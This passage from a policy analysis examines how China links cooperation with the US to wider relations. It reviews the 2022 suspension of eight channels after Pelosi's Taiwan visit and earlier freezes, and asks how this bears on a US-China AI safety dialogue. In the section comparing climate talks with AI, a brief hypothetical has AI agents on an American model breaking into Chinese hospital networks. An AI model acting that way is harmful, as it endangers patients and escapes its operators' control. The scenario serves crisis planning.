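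*Mutual respect* means treating China as an equal and leaving its political system and core interests alone, which goes beyond courtesy. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in *Sherman visit shows US' condescending attitude does not work on China* that the central problem was American unwillingness to accept China's rise and deal with it as an equal. Xin expected several more "rounds of contests" before Washington adjusted. Beijing did not always show the same respect. It first offered Sherman, the second most senior official in the State Department, a meeting with Xie, who ranked third among four vice-ministers. The Diplomat reported that the dispute over this offer almost stopped her visit.

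The newest term is a *constructive relationship of strategic stability*. The two presidents agreed on it in Beijing in May 2026 as the "new positioning" for ties, Wang Yi said in Xinhua's *China ready to work with U.S. to promote constructive relationship* (2026). Nuclear strategists usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first, but Wang uses it much more broadly. On 30 June he told Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, that it required a longer list of areas for cooperation, a shorter list of problems and extra care over Taiwan. According to Xinhua's *Chinese FM says China, US should stay on course* (2026), he also said the formula would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", which covers the rest of Trump's term.

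The new formula is friendlier than the lists of 2021, and both governments are supposed to act on it. Xie Feng, who handed over those lists, is now China's ambassador in Washington. At the November 2026 National Committee dinner where Bessent discussed AI, Xie called for cooperation to be the main theme of relations, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能* (2026). He described the relationship as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The formula sets no test that Washington could clearly pass or fail, so Beijing can cite it to defend the AI dialogue when relations are good or to suspend it when they are bad.

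### AI risk and chip controls

At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Chinese delegation discussed AI risk and complained about American restrictions in the same meeting. Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while the Chinese said they had rebuked Washington over its "restrictions and pressure". Chinese experts quoted in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) welcomed the meeting but said it was crucial for Washington to give up "technological protectionism" and work towards common solutions. They were treating a change in chip policy as a precondition for progress on safety.

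Two years later, Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, publicly suggested that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might "create a better atmosphere" for the AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He was suggesting that Beijing argue about the controls elsewhere, not that it accept them. His dissent is modest, but his position is closer to Kerry's than to Wang's.

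By the autumn of 2026 the two governments were doing roughly what Sun had suggested. Washington kept its chip controls out of the September trade talks, and Greer said they had not come up in the talks on the AI mechanism either, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. A few days later Guo welcomed the new AI dialogue as an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In October Wang Yi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to govern AI together and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported no complaint about chips alongside the remark.

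Beijing repeated its complaints in November. On the 13th, Wang told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should cooperate more on AI, and in the same speech he opposed politicising their cooperation and stretching the idea of security too far, according to Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*. Three days later, Washington issued its new rules on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also called for consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Guo called the US measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Wang had also used the phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" in his bottom lines of 2021.

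Both ministries also said that the rules ran against what the two presidents had agreed. Neither used this as an argument for suspending the AI dialogue, which the presidents had also agreed to. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments then confirmed an AI session for 27 November, eleven days after the new rules. Beijing objected to the controls as strongly as it had in Geneva, but this time it did not make resolving those objections a condition of discussing AI risk.

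### Principle or bargaining

Shi wrote in *Climate crisis* in September 2021 that Beijing saw American climate diplomacy as part of a "grand bargain". On this reading, Wang's oasis remark was an opening bid. Chinese leaders may instead believe that cooperation cannot survive in a hostile relationship. Official statements cannot show which explanation is right, because a government could repeat the same line for years whether it was sincere or bargaining. Chinese scholars writing in state media are little more help, since they have good reason to stay close to the official line.

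Beijing's behaviour in the weeks after the oasis remark is better evidence. Kerry had come to Tianjin partly to press China to stop financing coal plants abroad. On 21 September Xi told the United Nations that China would build no new ones. The promise required little change, because China had not funded any new foreign plants that year, as Edmund Downie, a researcher at Columbia University, pointed out in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 2 September 2021* (2021). But Xi acted on the problem even though Washington had not met the demands on the lists. Making the promise at the United Nations also let him avoid seeming to do it for Kerry.

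Three days later Meng reached a deal with American prosecutors and flew home, which settled one of the demands. In November the two governments issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow, even though most of the other demands on Beijing's lists were still unmet and Washington had just announced a pact to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. If Beijing had meant its doctrine literally, it would have waited for much more than Meng's release before signing.

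Chinese and American climate envoys also tried to keep up regular exchanges when relations were in crisis, helped by their personal ties, according to the University of Bath's *Why renewed China-US cooperation bodes well for climate action*. Xie Zhenhua, Kerry's Chinese counterpart, had been more welcoming than Zhao from the start. In early 2021, he wrote in *Converting Rivalry into Win-Win Cooperation* that the two countries' "biggest test" was their readiness to work together at that year's environmental summits. Just after Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent, Liu (2024) repeated in *Only real option* that climate could not be separated from the wider relationship. But Liu also wrote that climate diplomacy was "alive and well" and would continue whoever won the American election. Washington then pulled back when Trump won and announced that the United States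 would leave the Paris climate agreement.

Trade provides the strongest evidence for the bargaining reading. In December 2025 Vice Premier He Lifeng held a friendly video call with Bessent and Greer around the time another foreign ministry spokesman repeated China's position on chip exports, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). On 23 and 24 November 2026, a week after the new chip rules, officials met in Beijing to discuss farm trade, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). If no field could be separated from the relationship, farm trade should have suffered too. Beijing seems to apply the doctrine less strictly where China has more to lose.

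Even so, Beijing probably does believe that bad relations limit cooperation, so it would be wrong to call the doctrine a bluff. Chen, in *Cornerstone of China-U.S. climate cooperation faces great challenge*, observes that when relations have improved, climate has been one of the first areas of cooperation. Many Americans would accept this as a description of what has happened. Downie, too, thought that tensions put a "ceiling" on what the climate talks could achieve. But Beijing also decides, case by case, whether to limit cooperation further by walking out.

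An arms sale to Taiwan would be a better test of whether Beijing holds this position on principle than another round of chip rules. If Beijing postponed an AI working meeting after a sale but kept answering the incident line, it would be protesting while giving up little. If it also shut down the line, even though its own officials worry about AI escaping control, it would be accepting a real danger to make its point. That would be much stronger evidence of principle, unless Beijing was betting that Washington would ask first to restore the line.

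## China's suspension of eight channels in August 2022

On 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan, China's foreign ministry broke off eight kinds of contact with the United States. They included climate talks, which both governments had said benefited the whole world, and military meetings meant to keep ships and aircraft from colliding. The episode is the best available evidence of how a dispute over Taiwan could affect the AI dialogue.

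### From the first report to the notice

Beijing had four months to prepare for Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which the Japanese broadcaster Fuji News Network first reported on 6 April. The next day Wang Yi promised a firm response, and Pelosi's spokesman announced that she had Covid-19 and would postpone the trip. On 19 July the Financial Times reported that she would go in August. *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs these events from public statements and draws on interviews with more than a dozen people each in the United States and China. The American interviewees thought Beijing had used the delay to plan its response, so the foreign ministry probably did not draw up its list of channels to suspend in anger.

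Biden and Xi spoke by phone on 28 July, and Xi reportedly asked Biden to stop Pelosi's visit (Sachdeva 2022, *Xi Jinping asked Biden to stop Nancy Pelosi from visiting Taiwan*). Some of the Chinese interviewees believed the two leaders must have agreed that she would not go, because otherwise the call would not have taken place. But Biden could not order her to stay home, because the Speaker does not answer to the president. Many Americans thought Beijing did not understand this. The Chinese interviewees disagreed among themselves about how much influence a president has over Congress in practice.

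Pelosi, the first Speaker to visit Taiwan since Newt Gingrich in 1997, landed in Taipei late on 2 August and left the following evening. On 4 August China began live-fire drills around the island and fired missiles over it. The foreign ministry published its notice on the afternoon of the 5th.

According to China Daily, the Chinese embassy said that Washington had no reason to be surprised, because China had warned that a visit would badly disrupt exchanges and cooperation. China's public warnings had been general. In the statements that Scobell and colleagues list, Chinese officials threatened countermeasures and consequences but did not mention climate or any other channel. Unless private warnings were more specific, American officials knew that China would retaliate but not which talks it would suspend.

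### Three cancellations and five suspensions

The notice, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), consists of a short introduction and eight numbered lines. The ministry said it was "canceling" three items:

1. talks between theatre commanders, the officers in charge of each country's forces in a region;
2. the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between the two defence ministries;
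3. meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which deals with safety at sea and in the air.

It was "suspending" the other five:

4. cooperation on the repatriation of illegal immigrants;
5. legal assistance in criminal matters;
6. cooperation against transnational crimes;
7. counternarcotics cooperation;
8. talks on climate change.

The ministry set no end date and no conditions for resuming any of them.

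According to The Diplomat, "suspension" implied that the climate break might be temporary, which made the military cancellations look more final. But a government can cancel one meeting and still hold the next. In the Chinese text, which the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* prints beside a translation, the first item refers to arranging a telephone call between theatre commanders, so Beijing seems to have dropped plans for a call rather than closed a line in regular use. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, expected the military talks to resume eventually, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Scrapping U.S.-China military talks deepens risk at dangerous time* (2022). They did, but the "cancelled" meetings took much longer to resume than the "suspended" climate talks.

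### How long each channel was closed

The table counts the months from the notice to the first formal meeting, call or, for migrants, return flight.

| Channel | What it did | First formal contact afterwards | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders | Let regional commanders speak directly | September 2024, video call | 25 |
| Defence policy talks | Planned the year's military exchanges and discussed policy disputes | 8–9 January 2024, meeting at the Pentagon | 17 |
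| Maritime safety talks | Reviewed risky encounters between ships and aircraft | 3–4 April 2024, working group in Honolulu | 20 |
| Migrant returns | Sent home Chinese citizens with no right to stay in the United States | By late June 2024, charter flight to China | At most 23 |
| Legal assistance | Helped with evidence and individual criminal cases | Date unclear | Unclear |
| Transnational crime | Linked police work in the two countries | Date unclear | Unclear |
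| Counternarcotics | Coordinated action against drugs and the chemicals used to make them | January 2024, working group in Beijing | 18 |
| Climate | Brought the two envoys together to negotiate | Mid-November 2022, formal talks at a UN conference in Egypt | 3 |

Legal assistance and police work depend heavily on individual requests, so it is hard to say when they resumed.

The gaps in military talks began before China's suspension. The defence policy talks were last held in September 2021 (U.S. Department of Defense, 2024) and the maritime safety talks in December 2021 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). Each gap lasted about 28 months, of which 8 to 11 came before Pelosi's trip. The maritime talks are annual, so the first round the suspension prevented was probably the one due at the end of 2022. The pandemic had already disrupted contact, and the January 2024 meeting was the two militaries'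 first formal in-person meeting in four years, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

The three-month figure for climate understates the disruption to that channel. Formal talks restarted in November 2022, but only on the sidelines of a conference that both envoys were already attending. Kerry and Xie next met in July 2023 in Beijing, 11 months after the notice, according to their *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023). They published that statement, their first substantial agreement since the freeze, on 14 November 2023, 15 months after the notice.

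### How the channels came back

Kerry said in October 2022 that formal climate talks could resume only if Biden and Xi decided they should, according to E&E News' *Biden's thaw with China could shape the climate talks*. The next month, he and Xie Zhenhua attended COP27, that year's UN climate conference, in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* (Bearak and Friedman, 2022) reported that they met at least three times in the first few days, once beside the main hall and once in a VIP room. Kerry insisted that these were informal talks and not negotiations, which was consistent with his October statement.

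Biden and Xi met in Bali, Indonesia, on 14 November. Soon afterwards the envoys talked for about 45 minutes in the Chinese delegation's offices, according to Global Times' *Resumption of talks between China, US pushes COP27 to yield concrete results*, and Kerry confirmed to CNN (2022) that formal talks had resumed. The envoys had already been meeting at the same conference a week earlier, and had lacked only permission to hold formal talks.

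Washington appears to have conceded very little to get the climate talks reopened. The White House (2022) said that the presidents had agreed at Bali to "empower key senior officials" to work on climate and other global problems. Biden told Xi there that American policy on Taiwan had not changed, as he had told him by telephone five days before Pelosi landed. He may have said more in private, but Beijing reopened the climate talks without any public American concession on Taiwan, and about five weeks after Washington introduced the chip controls.

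At Sunnylands, an estate in California, the two envoys traded one climate commitment for another. China agreed that its 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, which the United States had long wanted, according to CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation*. The United States acknowledged the expectation that rich countries would provide $100 billion in climate finance for poorer ones, an awkward subject in Congress. Both sides also agreed to start a working group they had first announced in 2021. The statement contains nothing on Taiwan, tariffs or chips. Once the presidents had let them negotiate, the envoys kept to climate, much as Kerry had wanted from the start.

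The Bali meeting did not restore the three military channels. The two defence ministers met in Cambodia a week later, but relations worsened again after the balloon incident in February 2023. China then refused meetings between the defence ministers because the United States had sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became China's defence minister that March. The United States kept the sanctions, but they stopped being an obstacle when China dismissed Li in October for unrelated reasons.

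Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks at Woodside on 15 November 2023. Officials held the policy talks within two months and the maritime talks within five. The new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, spoke to Lloyd Austin by video on 16 April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call* (2024). The theatre commanders did not speak until September, ten months after the presidents had approved it. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, then spoke to the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea, rather than the head of the Eastern Theatre Command, which ran the 2022 drills around Taiwan.

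Drug cooperation also resumed through the Woodside summit, in exchange for the United States lifting export restrictions on a Chinese police institute. Cooperation on migrant returns came closest to resuming through ordinary official contacts, but it too resumed after the summit. No channel whose resumption date is known formally resumed before the presidents had met.

The length of the freeze therefore depended partly on when the two presidents met. Biden and Xi met in person in November 2022 and not again until November 2023, so a channel they did not restore at the first meeting had to wait for the second. Trump and Xi met more often in 2026. If Beijing suspended the AI dialogue in a year with such frequent meetings, the two leaders could restore it within weeks, unless Beijing had also cancelled their meetings.

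### What stayed open

White House spokesman John Kirby said on 5 August that some military channels remained open (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022, *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*). Jacob Stokes of CNAS said the remaining channels were high-level links, such as those between the two presidents and between Jake Sullivan and Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat (Xue, 2022, *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing's Military Action Around Taiwan*). Beijing had cut the lower-level dialogues, which Stokes described as more scripted but better at building understanding over time.

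But Chinese officials did not respond to calls from senior Pentagon officials in the week of the visit, an American official told Reuters in a report carried by Lincoln Daily News. Washington took this as a show of displeasure rather than the end of the channel, though the channel was effectively closed that week, while China was firing missiles over Taiwan.

A year later Wu Qian, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that military communication between the two countries "has not stopped", according to the South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*. He was right in a narrow sense. Both embassies still had defence attachés, the officers who handle routine military contact, and Chinese officers had just attended a conference of defence chiefs in Fiji, hosted jointly by the American Pacific commander and his Fijian counterpart.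 China stayed away from two-sided talks but was still willing to meet Americans alongside representatives of about two dozen other countries.

China made the same distinction on climate. An unnamed climate expert said in *China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022) that China would remain active in the UN process and that the suspension would not affect its domestic targets. China did send a delegation to COP27, which put Kerry and Xie in the same building.

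### How much harm the break did

The suspension did little visible harm to climate policy. In the summer of 2022, an analyst quoted by S&P Global feared that exchanges with Chinese state companies, research institutes and industry associations might stop too. Others worried about COP27, which was less than 100 days away. Their concern was reasonable, since a 2014 deal between the two countries had laid the groundwork for the Paris Agreement and another in 2021 had helped the Glasgow conference. But formal talks resumed as COP27 entered its second week, so the main loss was a few months of joint preparation for the summit.

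CSIS blames Pelosi's visit, which it misdates to 2021, for part of the delay to the climate working group. But the two governments had announced the group in Glasgow nine months before the visit and still had not put it fully to work, so the suspension prolonged a delay that had already begun. Deborah Seligsohn and Ilaria Mazzocco, who wrote the CSIS piece, point out that both countries already had almost all the tools they needed to cut emissions and that most of the critical steps were domestic.

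The military evidence is more worrying but no clearer. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had logged about 300 unprofessional and potentially dangerous incidents since September 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That period began almost a year before the suspension and includes the month when the maritime safety group last met, so holding the talks had not prevented such incidents. When the group met again in April 2024, a senior American military official said unsafe encounters had become less common in recent months. He would not say why, but said American behaviour had not changed. The decline began before the safety talks resumed, so the talks cannot have caused it. Chinese commanders may have received orders to be more careful as relations improved.

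The maritime talks may still be useful. CNN (2024) reported that each side sent 18 officials to Honolulu, and that an American official called the meeting critical to safe operations. The talks are meant to prevent collisions, but these are rare, so the absence of one during the 20-month gap in talks is poor evidence either way. *Halt of Sino-US military talks shows country's resolve to safeguard core interest* (Jiang, 2022) quotes Chinese observers who admitted that the cancellations raised the risk of conflict, though they held Washington responsible.

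More contact would not have prevented every misunderstanding. On 4 August 2022 the White House announced that it had delayed a test of its Minuteman III nuclear missile to avoid raising tensions. Chinese interviewees told Scobell and colleagues that they did not recognise this as a signal until American participants explained it at a Track II meeting, a discussion among scholars and former officials. But at least one part of the Chinese government had received the message and did not believe it. When a reporter asked about the delay on 5 August, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, replied that "responsible" was an awkward word for the United States to use about itself (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on August 5, 2022*, 2022).

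It is also unclear what Beijing gained. A senator led another congressional delegation to Taiwan on 14 August, and a second senator and two state governors followed before the end of the month. Chinese experts claim one success. The next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of going to Taipei, but they credit this to the military drills rather than the suspended talks.

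### Comparing climate with AI

Kerry said that suspending the climate talks "punishes the world". The Chinese embassy replied that the United States could not represent the whole world, and Xie, who had worked closely with Kerry, said Washington was "fully responsible" for the break, according to Caixin's *China’s Climate Envoy Blames U.S. for Beijing’s Decision to Halt Climate Talks* (2022). Chinese officials did not dispute that the danger was global, yet Beijing still stopped discussing it. American officials should therefore not expect Chinese worries about AI to be enough to protect the AI dialogue.

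But climate may be a poor guide to AI safety talks, because a government loses so little by missing a few climate meetings. China can build solar farms and close coal plants without consulting Washington. Bland recounts in *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda* that, while Kerry was in Beijing in July 2023, Xi said China alone would decide the path and pace of its climate policy. Warming also builds up over decades, so a three-month gap in talks makes almost no difference to it. In August 2022, Beijing could therefore protest loudly about Taiwan with very little harm to its own climate.

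An AI incident could be much more urgent. For example, agents running on an American company's model might break into Chinese hospital networks. Chinese engineers could disconnect the machines they knew about, but the company might be the only one that knew what the agents' instructions were, where else they were running and how to stop them. Beijing would need that information within hours. If its officials were refusing American calls in protest that week, the delay would harm Chinese hospitals.

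An AI incident would be urgent, which ought to make Beijing more reluctant to cut a channel for handling one than a climate working group. The military cancellations are a reason for doubt. A close pass between two fighter jets is also urgent, and Beijing still cancelled the meetings on how to avoid one. Urgency may have given the high-level lines some protection, since Beijing left them in place, but it then ignored the Pentagon's calls. Beijing might likewise leave the AI incident channel unanswered for the first week of a crisis over Taiwan, without ever announcing that it had closed the line.

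Exchanges of testing methods can wait, as climate meetings can, and each government can go on testing its own companies' models in the meantime. A suspension would do harm later, because officials need those routine meetings to agree on what counts as a serious incident and to get to know the people they would call during one. Methane had not changed when Kerry and Xie resumed discussing it in 2023, but after a break of 17 or 20 months, like those in the military talks, AI officials would face several new generations of models, and a threshold they had agreed on before the break might no longer make sense.

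AI officials would also find it harder to keep talking informally. The UN climate conference brings both countries' negotiators together every year, so Kerry and Xie could meet there without either government admitting that talks had resumed. International meetings on AI exist, but none is yet as well established.

The trigger could be different too. Biden had no authority to stop Pelosi from visiting Taiwan, whereas Trump controls the timing of arms sales to it. He could avoid announcing a sale in the week before an AI meeting, but if he did so regularly, Beijing would learn that it could delay the weapons by scheduling AI meetings.

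## How talks are chosen for suspension

In 2022 Beijing stopped talks on subjects ranging from climate to the return of migrants, but it usually stops far fewer. It also stopped talks after American actions in 1999, 2008, 2010, 2014 and twice in 2024. In 2026 it held back a Pentagon official's visit and reportedly threatened to cancel a summit while an arms sale to Taiwan was still undecided. Unlike a suspension, which punishes Washington for something it has already done, a threat might prevent the action.

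| Trigger | Channel stopped | Gap | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | Senior military contacts | 8 months | Compensation agreement, then defence talks |
| Same | Arms control talks | 14 months | American envoy's visit to Beijing |
| Same | Human rights dialogue | Some months, exact length unclear | Quiet back-channel contact |
| Taiwan arms sale, October 2008 | Military exchanges | About 5 months | Policy talks under a new US president |
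| Taiwan arms sale, January 2010 | Some military exchanges, including a visit by the US defence secretary | 8 months to an invitation, 12 to the visit | Chinese president's coming trip to Washington, probably |
| US indictment of Chinese officers, May 2014 | Cyber working group | 18 months | Summit deal that created a new dialogue |
| Taiwan arms sales, July 2024 | Nuclear arms control consultations | Unclear | Unclear |
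| Taiwan arms sales, November 2024 | Defence ministers' meeting | 10 months | Video call with a new US defence secretary |
| Taiwan arms sales, one approved and one pending, 2026 | Elbridge Colby's visit to Beijing | Not made by early December 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Possible Taiwan arms sale, September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit (threat only) | None | Summit went ahead with no sale |

### Suspensions after an American act

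In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called it a mistake. On 10 May Beijing stopped senior military contacts, arms control talks and the human rights dialogue. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the military contacts as postponed in one account and suspended in another, wording as loose as in 2022. RFE/RL (1999) reported that Washington was also postponing official visits to China by 10 May because of violent anti-American demonstrations there.

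On 15 November 1999, before talks on defence, arms control or human rights had formally resumed, American and Chinese negotiators agreed terms for China's entry to the World Trade Organization, which Beijing badly wanted. In December the two governments agreed on compensation for the bombed Chinese embassy in Belgrade and for American diplomatic buildings that Chinese rioters had damaged. Five weeks later a senior Chinese general flew to the United States for defence talks, according to *Military Exchanges Between China and the U.S* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Formal arms control talks resumed only in July 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-China Arms Talks Resume*. Discussion of human rights restarted through back channels, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Quietly Rekindle Key Discussions*.

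Arms sales to Taiwan produced narrower breaks. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for the US Congress, describes repeated cycles in which China's armed forces suspended exchanges and then chose when to resume them. They did so after President George W. Bush notified Congress of sales in October 2008, and again after Barack Obama did in January 2010. Some contact continued during both breaks. In December 2008, during the first, the Chinese navy began anti-piracy operations in the Gulf of Aden, where it cooperated with the US Navy and others. In May 2010, during the second, a Pentagon official and the American commander in the Pacific attended a wider government dialogue in Beijing. China declined to host Defense Secretary Robert Gates that June, but in October its defence minister invited him to visit in January 2011. Gates arrived about a week before President Hu Jintao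 left for a state visit to Washington.

The 2014 suspension followed a dispute over hacking rather than Taiwan. On 19 May the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues that had first met the previous July. China's navy still joined the American-led RIMPAC exercise a few weeks later. The working group never resumed in that form, but in September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed to set up a new dialogue on cybercrime, which first met that December.

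In July 2024 Beijing put off further consultations on nuclear arms control, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Despite that dispute, the American and Chinese theatre commanders spoke by video two months later. Officials had held only one round of the nuclear consultations, in November 2023, and it is unclear when, or whether, they formally resumed. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement in November 2026 that covered nuclear risk reduction, but a leaders' statement does not replace talks between specialists.

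That November Dong Jun, the Chinese defence minister, refused to meet Lloyd Austin at a conference in Laos. Beijing again cited arms sales, as Washington had approved radars and air defence systems worth up to about $2 billion in late October. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reported that a senior American defence official doubted this was the real reason, noting that Beijing had given several other reasons in recent years, including sanctions and the balloon. Dong might also have been cautious about meeting Americans because he was China's third defence minister in three years and the armed forces were undergoing an anti-corruption purge. Xi himself had met Biden in Peru a few days earlier.

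Washington also suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen killings of June 1989 and did not restore senior exchanges until 1994, a longer gap than any that Beijing later imposed. After an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the Pentagon drafted a memo suspending contacts. The White House objected, Kan writes, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead approved contacts case by case.

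### Colby's visit and the summit threat

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, spent much of 2026 trying to visit Beijing. In February, after reports that Washington had put together a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, China cancelled a round of discussions about his trip. In May people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that China would not approve the visit until Trump decided on the package, according to Mint. But in July Chinese officials told Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, that "a previous decision on Taiwan arms sales" had delayed the visit, according to *China yet to invite Pentagon policy chief to Beijing* (Gökmen, 2026). That decision was probably the $11 billion package of December 2025.

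Beijing may have been holding back the visit to influence a decision, as the May account suggests, or to punish an earlier one, as Schriver's does. Both could be true, since refusing an invitation can serve either purpose and Beijing does not have to say which it intends.

Colby badly wanted to visit China and speak at its National Defense University. "He's obsessed," said one person quoted by Gökmen. By the autumn, the trip seems to have been one of the few military contacts China was still holding back. In September Admiral Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, head of the command responsible for the Taiwan Strait, ending a two-year freeze in talks at that level. The Korea Times reported that officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Colby was still waiting at the start of December,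 although Washington had been preparing separate trips for him and Pete Hegseth for months.

The reported threat to cancel Xi's September visit was much larger. Cancelling would have hurt Trump, who wanted diplomatic achievements before the midterm elections, but Xi also stood to lose a state dinner and progress on tariffs. One of Kyodo's sources, in a report carried by The Straits Times, said China was being cooperative and not hindering dialogue with the United States. That is compatible with a private warning, but it suggests Beijing hoped not to have to act on it.

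### What the delayed arms package can prove

The threat cannot have started the delay, because Washington had planned to notify Congress of the $14 billion package in February 2026, seven months before Kyodo's report, and put it off after Beijing objected. That month Xi told Trump to handle arms sales with "prudence". In March a source told Reuters that "everything is done" and that only Trump's approval was missing, according to Newsmax's *Sources* (2026). Reuters' sources thought he might sign after his trip to Beijing, then due at the end of March. The trip took place in May, and Washington then paused the sale, according to Wu's *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled* (2026).

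We also can't tell whether the threat prolonged the delay. In early August, Republican congressman Michael McCaul expected Trump to send the package to Congress soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). The reported threat came five weeks later, and no sale followed. This would be consistent with a successful threat, but McCaul may have been too optimistic. American administrations have timed arms approvals around meetings with Chinese leaders for decades, so Trump might well have waited until after the summit even without a warning from Beijing.

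The missing approval may have other explanations. American officials checked whether the United States had enough weapons for its war with Iran, according to UA.News' *Trump has yet to approve $14 billion Taiwan arms sale*. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* suggests that limited manufacturing capacity may matter more than China. Limited capacity explains slow deliveries better than a missing approval, since Washington approved the $11 billion package while Taiwan was already waiting for earlier orders. Concern about stockpiles is more plausible, but the war began only in late February, the month Washington had first planned to notify Congress.

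Beijing's objections therefore probably contributed to the delay, especially since Trump said openly that he was using the package to negotiate. But he may have been protecting the trade truce, in which case Colby's visit and the talks between officials had little to do with the delay.

Analysts also disagree about what Beijing wanted. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA specialist on China, told the Financial Times that Beijing wanted to delay the announcement until after Xi's visit to spare him embarrassment. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought Beijing would use military visits to get the package delayed, divided or reduced. If Wilder is right, Beijing got what it wanted on 24 September. But the package had still not been announced two months later, when Cooper expected no announcement for at least another month, according to Fakti's *Expert*.

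The summit schedule may be enough to explain the delay in the arms sale. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) cites analysts who noted that the presidents were due to meet twice more that year. Each new summit gives Washington another reason to wait, even if Beijing does not repeat its reported threat. If Washington approved the sale soon after the December G20 meeting, with no other summit close, that would suggest that timing was the main obstacle. Approving it just before a summit would be a better test of whether Beijing meant the threat.

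The size of the package adds to Beijing's leverage. Kan notes that Bush and Obama let sales pile up, then notified Congress of them all on one day. Some critics thought this led Beijing to expect a change of policy and to demand more. An American official said in the autumn that Washington had become much more likely to split the $14 billion package. It would be hard to know whether a split was a concession to Beijing, a response to low stockpiles or a sensible way to make arms sales routine again.

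### Five possible rules

The ratings below are judgements about each channel as it was when Beijing stopped it. "Easy to restart" means officials could resume the channel just by arranging a meeting.

| Channel | Matters more to Washington | Cheap for Beijing to stop | Visible | Easy to restart | Close to the grievance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military contacts, 1999 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
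| Arms control, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Human rights, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Military exchanges, 2008 and 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber group, 2014 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear talks, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Defence ministers, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colby's visit, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
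| Summit, 2026 (threat only) | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |

Beijing may suspend the talks that matter more to Washington than to Beijing. This explanation fits almost every case, but it would also fit many talks that Beijing left alone, because Washington proposes so many. For example, American officials wanted the theatre commanders to speak in 2024, and Beijing allowed it. It is also hard to judge how much Washington values a channel. American officials admitted to Robertson that the military talks accomplished little, but still thought it important to hold them. Kan describes a long debate in Washington about whether such eagerness gives China's armed forces too much leverage, and lists making fewer "eager requests" as one option.

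*Beijing loses little by stopping.* This rule has better support, because it also helps explain why Beijing spared the trade deal of 1999, the piracy patrols of 2008 and the naval exercise of 2014, which all offered China something it wanted. Talks on avoiding collisions look like an exception, since an accident would hurt China too. But Kurt Campbell, who worked on Asia policy under Clinton and Obama, argued that China deters opponents by keeping them uncertain. If so, its officers may see some benefit in keeping the Americans uncertain.

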